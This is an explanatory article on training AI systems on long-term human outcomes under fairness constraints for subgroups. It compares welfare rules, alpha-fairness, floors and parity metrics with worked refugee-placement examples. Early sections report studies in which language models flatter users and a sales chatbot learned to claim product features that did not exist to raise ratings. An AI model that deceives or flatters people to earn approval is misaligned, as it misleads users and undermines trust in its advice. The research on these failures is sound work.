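# Training AI on human outcomes with fairness constraints for subgroups

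## Rewarding an AI for what happens to people

Developers can train an AI system on a measure of how people fare, such as whether they find work, stay healthy or feel satisfied with their lives. Most systems in wide use learn from more immediate signals, such as clicks, viewing time or a thumbs-up. In 2026 several groups of researchers proposed training on how people fare instead. Such a measure is usually an average over a population, and a system can raise the average while leaving some people worse off. Fairness constraints for subgroups are rules that forbid gains of this kind. A subgroup is a set of people defined by one or more attributes, such as age, sex, origin or income.

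The training method behind most of these proposals is reinforcement learning. A system takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure then adjusts the system so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The rule by which the trained system chooses its actions is its policy. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and nothing along the way. Where consequences stretch over time, designers usually add up the rewards and count later ones for slightly less, so that training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

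$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The arithmetic is the same whether $r_t$ counts clicks or recoveries from illness, but the resulting policies can be very different.

### Approval and engagement

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text. Developers then tune it using human judgement. Raters compare two responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these marks to score any response, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score well. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Sharma, McCain and colleagues note in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that developers now also train on synthetic data generated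 from written specifications of good behaviour, but that human feedback is still central.

Recommender systems, which choose the next post or video, usually learn from engagement. Between 2012 and 2016, YouTube worked towards a billion hours of viewing a day, according to Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*. But it also suppressed clickbait and later added measures of user satisfaction.

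Approval and engagement are appealing mainly because they arrive immediately and in enormous numbers. For many tasks they are also good measures, since a user can quickly see whether a piece of code runs. Advice about the user's own life is harder to judge. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a study in which Myra Cheng and colleagues asked 11 language models about personal conflicts. The models endorsed the user's side 49% more often than human respondents did. More than 2,400 participants then talked to a flattering or a non-flattering model. They trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to return to it, but it left them more convinced that they were right and less inclined to apologise. They also judged the two kinds of model equally objective, so a rater told to mark down flattery would probably miss much of it.

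Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in real use. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion. This is only a correlation, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. The researchers also tested a standard reward model on 360 prompts designed to elicit this behaviour. Selecting the responses it scored highest barely changed how common the behaviour was. This is less alarming than if the reward model had favoured the behaviour, but it suggests that training with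 it would do little to reduce the harm.

The cleanest demonstration that training on approval can lower benefit comes from a toy shop. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise simulated customers, and scored the result by a "true utility": 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase lacked the feature the customer needed, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid. When the reward was the customer's satisfaction at the end of the chat, satisfaction climbed during training while true utility sank below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim features the products did not have. When the simulated customer learned how the purchase turned out before giving a rating, both measures rose. Liang and colleagues then tried the two kinds of model on 200 human participants:

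| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differ, so a company that looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The outcome here is whether a television has the right resolution, which a simulation can determine in seconds. This result doesn't show whether the same approach works for outcomes that take months.

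### The case for later outcomes

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, make the fullest case for changing the reward. They want every provider of language models to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. They object to rewarding next-turn approval partly because it encourages flattery, but mostly because it misses effects that build up over time. For example, a user may keep asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may well be true, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. A rater who sees one turn at a time will not penalise it. Usage-based pricing and retention targets add to the problem, because the better outcome for the user may involve less use of the product.

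They describe three kinds of training signal that could reach further, each harder to obtain than the last. The easiest is a set of per-turn markers, which are features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it helps the user tolerate ambiguity, invites the user to see another person's perspective, or keeps sympathy separate from endorsement. A developer can score these immediately, but until someone shows that they predict the outcomes that matter, they are proxies, measures used in place of the real outcome because they are easier to observe.

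A more expensive signal comes from a model that reads part of a conversation and predicts how things will eventually turn out. If it forecasts a later life satisfaction of 6.0 before a reply and 6.2 after it, the reply immediately earns a reward of 0.2. Over a conversation, these rewards add up to the last forecast minus the first, so a rise that later replies reverse adds nothing to the total. Potential-based shaping uses this property to spread a late reward over earlier steps without changing which policy is best. This holds only if the real outcome enters the reward at the end, and a developer who trains on the forecasts alone is training on a proxy again. Anderson and colleagues point out that shaping helps assign credit but doesn't settle what the objective should be.

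The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that ended in less regret or more clarity. This avoids having to work out how much each reply contributed to the outcome, but somebody must collect the outcomes over weeks or months.

Anderson and colleagues respond to several objections, including that follow-up surveys are too noisy, sparse and intrusive to train on. They reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which shape people's long-run outcomes without any audit, and they ask for opt-in, minimal and privacy-preserving measurement. That seems a strong reason to measure outcomes but a weaker reason to train on them, since an error that does little damage in a report can do a lot once a system optimises against it. Their own plan is to use follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only where researchers have validated them.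 Protecting privacy also makes fairness harder to check, because checking that no group loses requires knowing who belongs to which group, and opt-in samples will often have the least data on small groups.

The charge of paternalism is that optimising for well-being means imposing somebody's idea of a good life. They answer it by letting users pick the mode, see a short reason whenever the assistant pushes back, and overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels will steer people anyway. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) also relies on consent. It defines positive alignment as building AI that remains safe while actively supporting human flourishing as users themselves understand it, and it separates guidance that a user has authorised from goals that someone else sets on the user's behalf. Relying on choice and consent works reasonably well for a chatbot, but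 badly for a system that decides which town a refugee family will live in or who gets a place on a training course, because the people affected cannot switch modes.

Some critics would keep approval as the default because it makes assistants broadly usable. Anderson and colleagues agree, and ask only for an extra mode. Other critics would leave training alone and fix the problem in the product, with reminders or better menus. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep counteracting whatever the interface adds. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment that compares the two approaches.

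### Outcome indices

An outcome index is a number that summarises how a population fares. Resettlement agencies in the United States record whether a refugee has a job 90 days after arrival, and the share who do is an index of employment. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies each year of life by a weight, usually between 0 (no better than being dead) and 1 (full health), so two years at 0.5 count the same as one healthy year. Many surveys measure well-being with a single question, which Partnership on AI gives as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" A score on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, one of the instruments Anderson and colleagues recommend, is the sum of a person's ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much they agree with each of five statements.

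Each index leaves things out. The 90-day figure counts a night-shift warehouse job the same as a nursing job. Laukkonen and colleagues warn more generally that training on a single proxy, such as happiness or productivity, may distort the flourishing it is meant to promote.

These numbers are awkward to use as rewards because they arrive late. A person may exchange fifty messages with a chatbot in January and answer a life-satisfaction question in April, and it is hard to tell which messages affected the answer. This is the credit-assignment problem, and it gets worse as the delay grows. The simplest reinforcement learning methods give all fifty messages equal credit and rely on a very large number of conversations to sort out the useful ones. More data doesn't help with outcomes that take decades, because the model will be obsolete before the answers come in. Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo,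 in The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, therefore call for validated short-term stand-ins, such as the quality of close relationships. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) urges language researchers to build measures of how users change over time, partly so that developers can optimise for them. All three are research proposals, and researchers still have to do most of the validation.

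Proxies have a mixed record. In 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank posts by the "meaningful interactions" they were likely to produce, after surveying a panel of thousands of users about what they found meaningful. Partnership on AI interprets this as a proxy for well-being. A related change to Facebook's video product cut time on the site by an estimated 50 million hours a day, so the company had changed its objective, but it never published an evaluation of the effect on people's well-being. A proxy can also fail for a particular group. US health systems used past spending as a proxy for medical need and so underestimated the needs of Black patients.

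Outcomes are also noisy, because illness, luck and the labour market affect a person's life satisfaction far more than a chatbot is likely to. In national surveys, scores on a ten-point scale typically have a standard deviation of about 2 points. With that much variation, a trial needs roughly 6,300 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 points. To detect the same effect within one subgroup, it needs that many people from the subgroup in each arm.

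The reward should reflect the treatment effect, the difference the intervention makes to a person's outcome, because some outcomes would have happened anyway. Employment, for example, rises in a boom whatever an algorithm does. Estimating the treatment effect takes a comparison group. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that people who followed a chatbot's advice on a personal problem rated its value about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who ignored it, but the gap was just as large in a control group that had only chatted about hobbies. Rewarding a system on the first group's answers alone would have credited it with an effect it did not have.

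Finally, some outcome data is missing because people move away or stop answering surveys, and those who are doing badly may be the most likely to drop out. A policy can then look good because the average leaves out the people it failed.

### What an average leaves out

Even a perfectly measured index has a gap that better data will not fill. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the population and has an average outcome $\bar{Y}_g$, the population average is

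$$\bar{Y} = \sum_g p_g \bar{Y}_g$$

and a system rewarded on $\bar{Y}$ gains from any change that raises this sum. Imagine a job-placement service with 900 younger and 100 older clients, and two policies it could learn. The figures are invented, and show the share of clients in work:

| | Younger (900) | Older (100) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Policy A | 56% | 40% | 54.4% |
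| Policy B | 54% | 52% | 53.8% |

Training on the average selects policy A, under which ten older people don't get jobs they would otherwise have had. This can happen without malice or biased data. There are nine times as many younger clients as older ones, so a one-point gain for the younger group outweighs any loss of less than nine points for the older group.

Laukkonen and colleagues raise this danger at the scale of whole societies. They warn that optimising for the flourishing of wealthy, connected populations can take resources from others, and they expect models to serve the most legible and economically powerful preferences by default. Lehman and Ngo argue that a single global measure tends to override local context, and that models trained mostly on internet text are already worse at supporting minority populations. Anderson and colleagues also want developers to compare groups,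 but chiefly on whom the assistant affirms, disagrees with or refuses, and equal treatment in conversation would not guarantee that every group ends up better off.

A subgroup constraint applies to the outcomes themselves. In its simplest form, it requires the system to maximise $\bar{Y}$ subject to $\bar{Y}_g \geq b_g$ for every group, where $b_g$ is some minimum. A 50% minimum rules out policy A in the example, so the service learns policy B. Per thousand clients, twelve more older people and eighteen fewer younger people are in work, a net loss of six jobs. Whether that is a good trade depends on which rule one thinks is right, and the candidates range from fixed minimums to putting the worst-off group first. The constraint also protects only the groups its designers named. Within the older group, policy B could still help healthy people while leaving disabled people worse off, and the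 group's average would not show it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Arguments can establish which rule is defensible and what it commits its supporters to, but not how many jobs would be lost by following it. Mathematical proofs can put a limit on that loss for every case that meets their assumptions, but those assumptions often include knowing each person's treatment effect, which nobody does. Tests on past records are closer to practice. For example, a researcher can use several years of refugee placements to estimate what a different policy would have achieved. The records contain only the outcome of the placement each family received, so the estimate depends on how well a model predicts the outcomes of the other placements.

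Experiments with language models can show that a training method raises the score of the worst-served group, but the score usually comes from a reward model or a simulated user, as it did in most of Liang and colleagues' work, and may have little to do with how people's lives go. Randomised field trials measure effects on people's lives directly, so they are the best evidence on whether a policy helps or harms a subgroup, but few are large enough to give a precise answer for a small one. Systems already in use show how organisations respond to a target when money depends on it, but usually without a comparison group. Surveys and votes show how much weight people think a gain to one group should have against a gain to another.

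## Which rule should protect the subgroups

A designer could impose rules other than the 50% minimum in the job-placement example, and these can produce very different systems. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to compare the rules by hand. A resettlement agency has to place 100 refugees in two towns with room for 50 each. Each of the 50 refugees in group A has a 90% chance of finding work in town 1 and a 70% chance in town 2. For each of the 50 in group B, the chances are 20% and 10%. Everyone has a better chance in town 1, so the agency only has to decide who goes there.

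If $x$ members of B go to town 1, then $x$ members of A have to go to town 2, and the expected numbers of jobs are

$$J_A = 0.9(50-x) + 0.7x = 45 - 0.2x$$

$$J_B = 0.2x + 0.1(50-x) = 5 + 0.1x$$

Each place moved from A to B reduces A's jobs by 0.2 and increases B's by 0.1, so the total number of jobs falls as B's share of town 1 grows.

| Members of B in town 1 | Jobs for A | Jobs for B | Total jobs | A's job rate | B's job rate |
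|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 90% | 10% |
| 25 | 40 | 7.5 | 47.5 | 80% | 15% |
| 50 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 70% | 20% |

A lottery would produce the middle row on average, and Freund and colleagues note that many host countries in effect assign refugees at random today. A system trained on the average employment rate would learn to produce the top row, which adds 2.5 jobs and cuts B's chance of work by a third. Freund and colleagues call this unfair under any reasonable definition of group fairness, though someone who cares only about how many people have work would disagree. All three rows lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of results in which no group can gain unless another loses, so Pareto efficiency is no reason to prefer one over another.

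### Group weights

A welfare function combines the outcomes of individuals or groups into one score. The simplest one adds up everyone's outcomes. The economist John Harsanyi defended it in the 1950s by asking what a person would choose without knowing their place in society, a thought experiment now known as the veil of ignorance. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the 100 refugees has a 50% chance of work under the top row and a 45% chance under the bottom row. If they care only about the odds, they will pick the top row. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) gives the usual objection, that the total is the same whether half the population has a welfare of 1 and the other half 0, or everyone has 0.5.

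Group weights are the smallest change that responds to this. The designer maximises

$$W = \sum_g w_g \, p_g \bar{Y}_g$$

where $p_g$ and $\bar{Y}_g$ are again a group's share of the population and its average outcome, and the weight $w_g$ sets how much a gain to that group counts relative to the same gain to another. The argument for unequal weights is that the same gain can matter more to some people. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, gives the examples of an extra dollar for a poor person rather than a rich one, or for a sick person rather than a healthy one. Weights also put the trade-off in the open, where people can dispute it, although somebody still has to choose them.

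In the two towns, the assignment changes only when a job for B counts for more than two jobs for A, and then B gets all 50 places in town 1. The weighted total is a straight line in $x$, so it is highest at one end or the other, except at a weight of exactly two, where every assignment ties. No choice of weights therefore singles out an even split. The switch is more gradual in real groups because they contain people with different prospects. But fixed weights would also keep favouring B if B's prospects overtook A's.

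### Alpha-fairness

Alpha-fairness avoids this by letting the weight depend on how well off each person or group already is. The score is

$$W_\alpha(u) = \begin{cases} \sum_i \dfrac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha \geq 0,\ \alpha \neq 1 \\[2ex] \sum_i \log u_i & \text{if } \alpha = 1 \end{cases}$$

where $u_i$ is the outcome of person or group $i$. A small gain to $i$ raises the score by $u_i^{-\alpha}$ times the gain. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain total. At $\alpha = 1$, a gain to someone with half as much counts twice, and maximising the sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product of the outcomes. Economists call this the Nash product, after the bargaining theory that John Nash published in 1950. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the worst outcome matters.

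Suppose the agency applies the formula to the two groups' job rates, $r_A$ and $r_B$. Moving one more member of B into town 1 lowers A's rate by 0.4 percentage points and raises B's by 0.2, so the move improves the score when

$$\left(\frac{r_A}{r_B}\right)^{\alpha} > 2$$

In the top row the ratio of the rates is 9, and the first move is worthwhile only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.32. In the bottom row the ratio is 3.5, and the last move is worthwhile only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.55. Between these values the groups share the town, and an $\alpha$ of about 0.41 gives the even split that group weights could not single out. Maximizing the Nash product selects the bottom row, since 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 is larger than 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 or 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

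The main argument for alpha-fairness is that a few modest-looking conditions lead to it. Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, list four from welfare economics:

- A result that is better for everyone must score higher.
- Swapping two people's outcomes must leave the score unchanged.
- People whose outcomes are the same under two options must not affect the choice between them.
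- Changing the unit of measurement, say from years of work to months, must not change the ranking.

If small changes in outcomes never make the score jump, only power formulas of this kind and the logarithm satisfy all four conditions. A preference for more equal distributions then requires an $\alpha$ above zero. The swapping condition rules out group weights, because it allows a job for a member of B to count for more if B is badly off, but never simply because it goes to B. Anyone who thinks a group is owed something for past injustice will reject that condition. The four conditions do not determine the exact value of $\alpha$.

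A designer also has to decide whether $u_i$ stands for a group's outcome or an individual's. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) finds that the two choices generally lead to different allocations. In the two towns, using each refugee's own chance of work makes every swap worth the same amount, so the places flip from all A to all B at an $\alpha$ of about 0.41, with no sharing in between.

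Using realised outcomes makes a bigger difference. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses them in applying the same family of formulas to generative AI tools that must decide whether to ask the user a question first. For employment, a realised outcome is 1 or 0, and both numbers stay the same when raised to any positive power, so for every $\alpha$ below 1 the formula just counts jobs and picks the top row. When $\alpha$ is 1 or more, the formula breaks down if even one person is out of work. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* notes a related problem, which is that one person with a welfare of zero makes both the Nash product and the minimum zero, whatever happens to everybody else. With an index such as employment, it is therefore safer to apply the formula to group rates or predicted chances.

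The scores are easier to interpret when converted to the certainty equivalent, which *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses. The certainty equivalent is the outcome that would give the same score if everybody had it, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the geometric mean. By this measure, the bottom row is equivalent to a 37% job rate for both groups, and the top row to 30%.

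### The max-min rule

The max-min rule makes the worst-off group's outcome as high as possible:

$$\max \ \min_g \bar{Y}_g$$

B is worse off than A in every row, so the rule selects the bottom one, with 45 jobs. Its best-known defender is the philosopher John Rawls, who also argued from behind a veil of ignorance. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, show how the same thought experiment can produce such different answers. The person behind the veil ranks societies by

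$$\sum_i p_i \, \phi(u_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of turning out to be person $i$ and the function $\phi$ expresses their attitude to risk. If $\phi$ is a straight line, they follow Harsanyi and maximise the average. If $\phi$ is a square root, they prefer a society in which two people have 2 each (an average of 1.41 after taking roots) to one in which they have 1 and 3 (an average of 1.37). As their aversion to risk grows without limit, they end up looking only at the worst position. Much of the dispute between the plain total, alpha-fairness and max-min is therefore about how much risk it would be reasonable to take.

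Unlimited aversion to risk is hard to defend. If town 1 raised B's chance of work from 10% to only 10.1%, the max-min rule would still give B all 50 places, and A would lose ten jobs so that B could gain a twentieth of one. The rule also fails to rank the options when nobody can help the worst-off group. If there were a third group whose members had a 5% chance of work wherever they went, every division of the places between A and B would score the same.

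The usual fix is leximin, which helps the worst-off group first, then the next worst, and so on. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) gives a softer version, which sorts outcomes from lowest to highest and weights each less than the one before. Freund and colleagues find the highest minimum that every group could reach, then choose the assignment with the highest total employment among those that reach it.

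### Group floors

A group floor is a minimum average outcome that each group must reach, $\bar{Y}_g \geq b_g$, like the 50% in the job-placement example.

Sufficientarian philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt hold that it matters morally that people have enough, and that inequality above that level is acceptable. Floors fit this view. They are also practical because a policy-maker can set them in the units of the index and an auditor can check them. Sjef van Grinsven, a director at the Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers, told Freund and colleagues that the hard part of fairness is turning an abstract concept into choices that someone can program. A floor such as "at least 15% of group B in work" is such a choice, while an $\alpha$ of 0.41 would be hard to explain to a minister.

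In the two towns, a 15% floor for B requires 25 places and leaves 47.5 jobs, the same as the lottery. A floor's weakness is that raising B from 14.9% to 15% takes priority over any number of jobs for A, while raising B from 15% to 15.1% gets no priority. A floor may also be impossible to meet. B can't get above 20% in either town, so a common floor of 50% would rule out every assignment. Freund and colleagues therefore accept only floors that an agency could have met if it had known in advance who would arrive, allowing for fractional places. In practice this often means a lower floor for groups with poor prospects, and the agency will have to explain to B why its minimum is lower than A's.

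### The no-harm constraint and its baseline

The no-harm constraint is a set of floors that come from a baseline instead of a view about what is enough. No group may end below its baseline outcome $\bar{Y}_g^0$:

$$\bar{Y}_g \geq \bar{Y}_g^0 \quad \text{for every group } g$$

The rule that a system must leave no group worse off than the baseline follows the medical maxim "first, do no harm". It seems especially apt where people cannot opt out of the system.

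With the lottery as the baseline, though, the constraint permits no change at all in the two towns. A needs an employment rate of at least 80%, so B can have at most 25 places in town 1, and B needs at least 15%, so it must have at least 25. How restrictive the constraint is depends on how much people within each group differ. Here the members of each group are identical, so changing who gets the group's places can't improve its results. Suppose instead that half of B had a 30% chance of work in town 1 and 10% in town 2, while the other half had a 10% chance in both. B's averages would be the same as before, but an agency that gave B's 25 places in town 1 to the half who benefit from them would get ten jobs for B on average instead of 7.5, and A would lose nothing.

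It also depends heavily on the baseline. If the agency had spent a year using a system that maximised total employment, and took that year as its baseline, A would be entitled to its 90% and B would stay at 10%. Freund and colleagues consider a more generous alternative to the lottery, in which each group receives its proportional share of the places in every town and makes the best use of them. The aim is that no group should be worse off because of the presence of other groups. This alternative gives the same floors as the lottery in the original example, but raises B's floor from 15% to 20% in the version where half of B benefits from town 1.

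A no-harm constraint should compare each group's outcome with what it would have been without the system, because a baseline taken from the past can mislead when conditions change. In a recession, every group may fall below last year's employment rate whatever the system does, and in a boom, a system can hold a group back without breaching the constraint. A no-harm constraint also protects whatever advantages people had at the start, so it suits cases where the starting point was reasonably fair better than reforms meant to correct an unfair one.

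### Parity metrics

The rules so far apply to outcomes. Most research on fair machine learning has used parity metrics, which compare a rate, such as selection or error, between groups. If $D = 1$ means that the system selects a person, $M = 1$ that the person qualifies and $G$ is the person's group, three common versions are:

| Metric | What has to be the same in every group | Formula |
|---|---|---|
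| Demographic parity | the share selected | $P(D=1 \mid G)$ |
| Equalised odds | the share selected among people who qualify, and among people who do not | $P(D=1 \mid M, G)$ |
| Predictive parity | the share who qualify among those selected | $P(M=1 \mid D=1, G)$ |

Equalised odds and predictive parity can conflict. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people qualify in one group and 30 out of 100 in another, and that in both groups a test selects 80% of those who qualify and 20% of those who do not. The test satisfies equalised odds, but 48 of the 56 people it selects from the first group qualify (86%), against 24 of the 38 from the second (63%), so it fails predictive parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the field to a similar dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. A given score meant roughly the same risk for Black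 and white defendants, but the tool falsely flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can equalise both measures.

In the two towns, the result depends on which rate the agency equalises. Giving both groups the same share of the places in town 1 leads to the middle row. Kasy notes that people applying US discrimination law often take a ratio of selection rates below 80% as a sign of discrimination. By that standard, B needs at least 23 places, which leaves 47.7 jobs in total. B's job rate can't rise above 20%, and A's stays at 70% or more as long as the agency sends everyone to one town or the other. The agency can therefore equalise job rates only by lowering A's, for example by keeping some members of A from working. With both groups at 20%, the total is 20 jobs.

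### Parity against welfare

Kasy argues that most parity metrics measure the wrong thing, and contrasts two paradigms. Under the first, the fairness paradigm, unequal treatment is acceptable if it reflects differences in merit, defined as whatever serves the decision-maker's objective. For example, a company might use an algorithm to promote the employees it expects to be most profitable. The algorithm passes over a Black woman because it predicts that she will have children, and a Black man because it predicts that he will care for elderly relatives. If the predictions are right, an economist who looks for departures from profit maximisation will find no bias. Kasy also proves that equalised odds and predictive parity nearly hold automatically as profits approach the level a perfectly informed employer would reach, because error rates that are all near zero are also nearly equal, no matter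 how unequal the promotions are.

The welfare paradigm starts from what decisions do to the people they affect. Its typical objective is

$$E[v(Y)]$$

where $Y$ is a person's welfare and $v$ rises more slowly as $Y$ grows, so that gains to people who have less count for more. Demographic parity comes closer to this than the other metrics, because it makes no allowance for merit, but it still concerns selections and not lives. If one group starts a unit of welfare behind and selection is worth one unit, selecting both groups at the same rate leaves the gap exactly where it was.

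Kasy's result depends on nearly perfect prediction, which is rare. Employers work with small samples and poor proxies, and Kasy accepts that parity metrics can detect real distortions in such cases, such as those in the health systems that used spending as a proxy for need. Parity metrics can therefore still be useful, although a system can pass them and still widen inequality.

Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, make the related objection that parity metrics count how many people a system selects or rejects but don't measure how much difference selection makes to them. Rejection may harm a poor applicant far more than a rich one. In their model, a person has a welfare of $b_i$ if rejected and $a_i + b_i$ if selected, and the system selects the people whose selection raises an alpha-fair score most. At $\alpha = 1$, raising someone's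 welfare from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to the score, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds 0.29.

They then ask how much concern for fairness demographic parity represents. In one scenario, members of a disadvantaged group benefit somewhat less than others from being selected, for example because their job interviews are less likely to lead to offers. If the system selects 60% of the population, demographic parity corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.83. In most of their cases it corresponds to a value below 1, and at $\alpha = 1$ the system selects a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of everyone else. By this standard, demographic parity often does too little for the group it is meant to help.

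Parity may also require selecting people whom selection harms, as when a bank has to grant mortgages that end in eviction. When the number of people selected equals the number who qualify, equalised odds and predictive parity hold only if the system selects exactly the people who qualify, so they add nothing to a requirement for accuracy. The values of $\alpha$ come from invented, evenly spread benefits and would differ in a real population, but the objection that parity leaves out the size of the benefit doesn't depend on them.

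Liang and Lu prove that for any parity designer and any welfare designer of the kinds they study, some population exists in which the two would choose differently. The designers may still agree about many real populations, so the result does not refute parity. To illustrate the conflict, they imagine a clinic that knows only which of two equally large groups a patient belongs to. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of the other need treatment. Treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second gives 90% of patients in each group the right decision. Equalised odds forces the clinic to treat both groups at the same rate, and then only half of all patients get the right decision, whatever that rate is. The more a designer cares about equality between the groups, the worse this loss looks. Liang and Lu conclude that parity needs "novel justifications", because a choice from behind the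 veil of ignorance does not supply one.

### The case for parity

One justification is that discrimination is wrong even when it produces better outcomes overall. If the agency kept B out of town 1 because of its members' origin, many people would object no matter how many jobs this created. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to make this idea more precise. Some philosophers think fairness means treating like cases alike, so a score must mean the same thing for every group. Others think it means caring equally about each group, and they regard a difference between groups in the balance of errors as evidence that the designer did not care about them equally.

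The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* adds a reason to single out attributes such as race and gender. These attributes have limited people's access to jobs, education, credit and housing, and someone excluded from one is likely to be excluded from others. A welfare function that measures only one outcome, such as employment, would miss this accumulated disadvantage.

Another justification is that rates are easy to audit. An 80% threshold is crude, but an employer will find it hard to dispute, because an outsider can compare selection rates using only a list of decisions and each person's group. Checking a welfare function requires data on how people fared afterwards and an estimate of how they would have fared otherwise, and the organisation under investigation often controls both.

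These arguments support using parity as a warning more than as a training target. Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar whose work the encyclopedia discusses, thinks unequal error ratios suggest unfairness but are not themselves unfair, partly because they also depend on how common the predicted trait is in each group. The consequences of an error also matter. Falsely flagging more Black than white prisoners as high-risk seems unfair if they are kept in prison longer as a result, but not if they are offered extra help. Even committed critics of parity accept that it is useful for diagnosis, and object mainly to what happens when developers optimise for it.

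### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The 20-job result in the two towns is a clear case. A loses ten jobs in the max-min result too, but that isn't levelling down, because A's loss makes B's gain possible.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates the problem with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can flag more Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. At some point there are too many false alarms to go further, and a gap in detection remains. A method that requires equal detection rates then closes the gap by moving some white patients from high risk to low, so more white patients go undiagnosed and no Black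 patient benefits.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the parity metric, and changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least. The most accurate way to equalise two groups is therefore to change uncertain predictions in both, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. They also cite work by Dominik Zietlow and others on computer vision, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by detecting fewer true cases in every group. Researchers commonly report only the size of the gap, which doesn't show how it was narrowed.

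Mittelstadt and colleagues tested whether the better-off group's rate had to drop to help the other group. Using a standard set of US census records, they set a floor on each group's selection rate instead of requiring equal rates. As they raised the floor, the women's rate rose until it matched the men's, and the men's did not fall. The men's losses under ordinary parity were therefore avoidable, though avoiding them lowered overall accuracy more than ordinary parity did. They show these results on the training data because unseen data added noise, so the curves are probably smoother than a developer would see in practice.

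Other ways of enforcing equality can have the same effect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that a decision-maker maximising its own utility under predictive parity can do best by selecting people below a cut-off in one group, which passes over that group's strongest candidates. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) attributes the usual parity constraints to egalitarianism and offers a framework that also covers rules such as max-min. Some welfare functions have the same problem. One formula in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance of outcomes from the average outcome. For the group rates in the bottom row of the two-town table, lowering A's 70% raises the score if $\lambda$ exceeds 2, even though B gains nothing.

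Philosophers call the general complaint the levelling-down objection. It rests on the thought that a change cannot make things better if it is better for nobody. Strict egalitarians deny this because they hold that equality has value in itself. On their view, abolishing public housing would be an improvement in one respect if it removed an unfair gap in who received it. Few people think it would be an improvement overall. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value both equality and welfare and can say that the 20-job result is better in one way and much worse in total. Heidari and colleagues give a milder example. One model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A measure of equality alone ranks the first model higher, while their welfare measure ranks the second higher, in which four people gain and one loses very little. A pluralist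 could agree with the second ranking, but would have to say how much inequality a given gain can justify.

Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen, whose work Mittelstadt and colleagues report, reply that critics misread the principle of equality. They argue that it favours states in which everyone is better off over states in which everyone is worse off. This answers the objection by building a concern for welfare into the principle, but a parity metric does not account for welfare.

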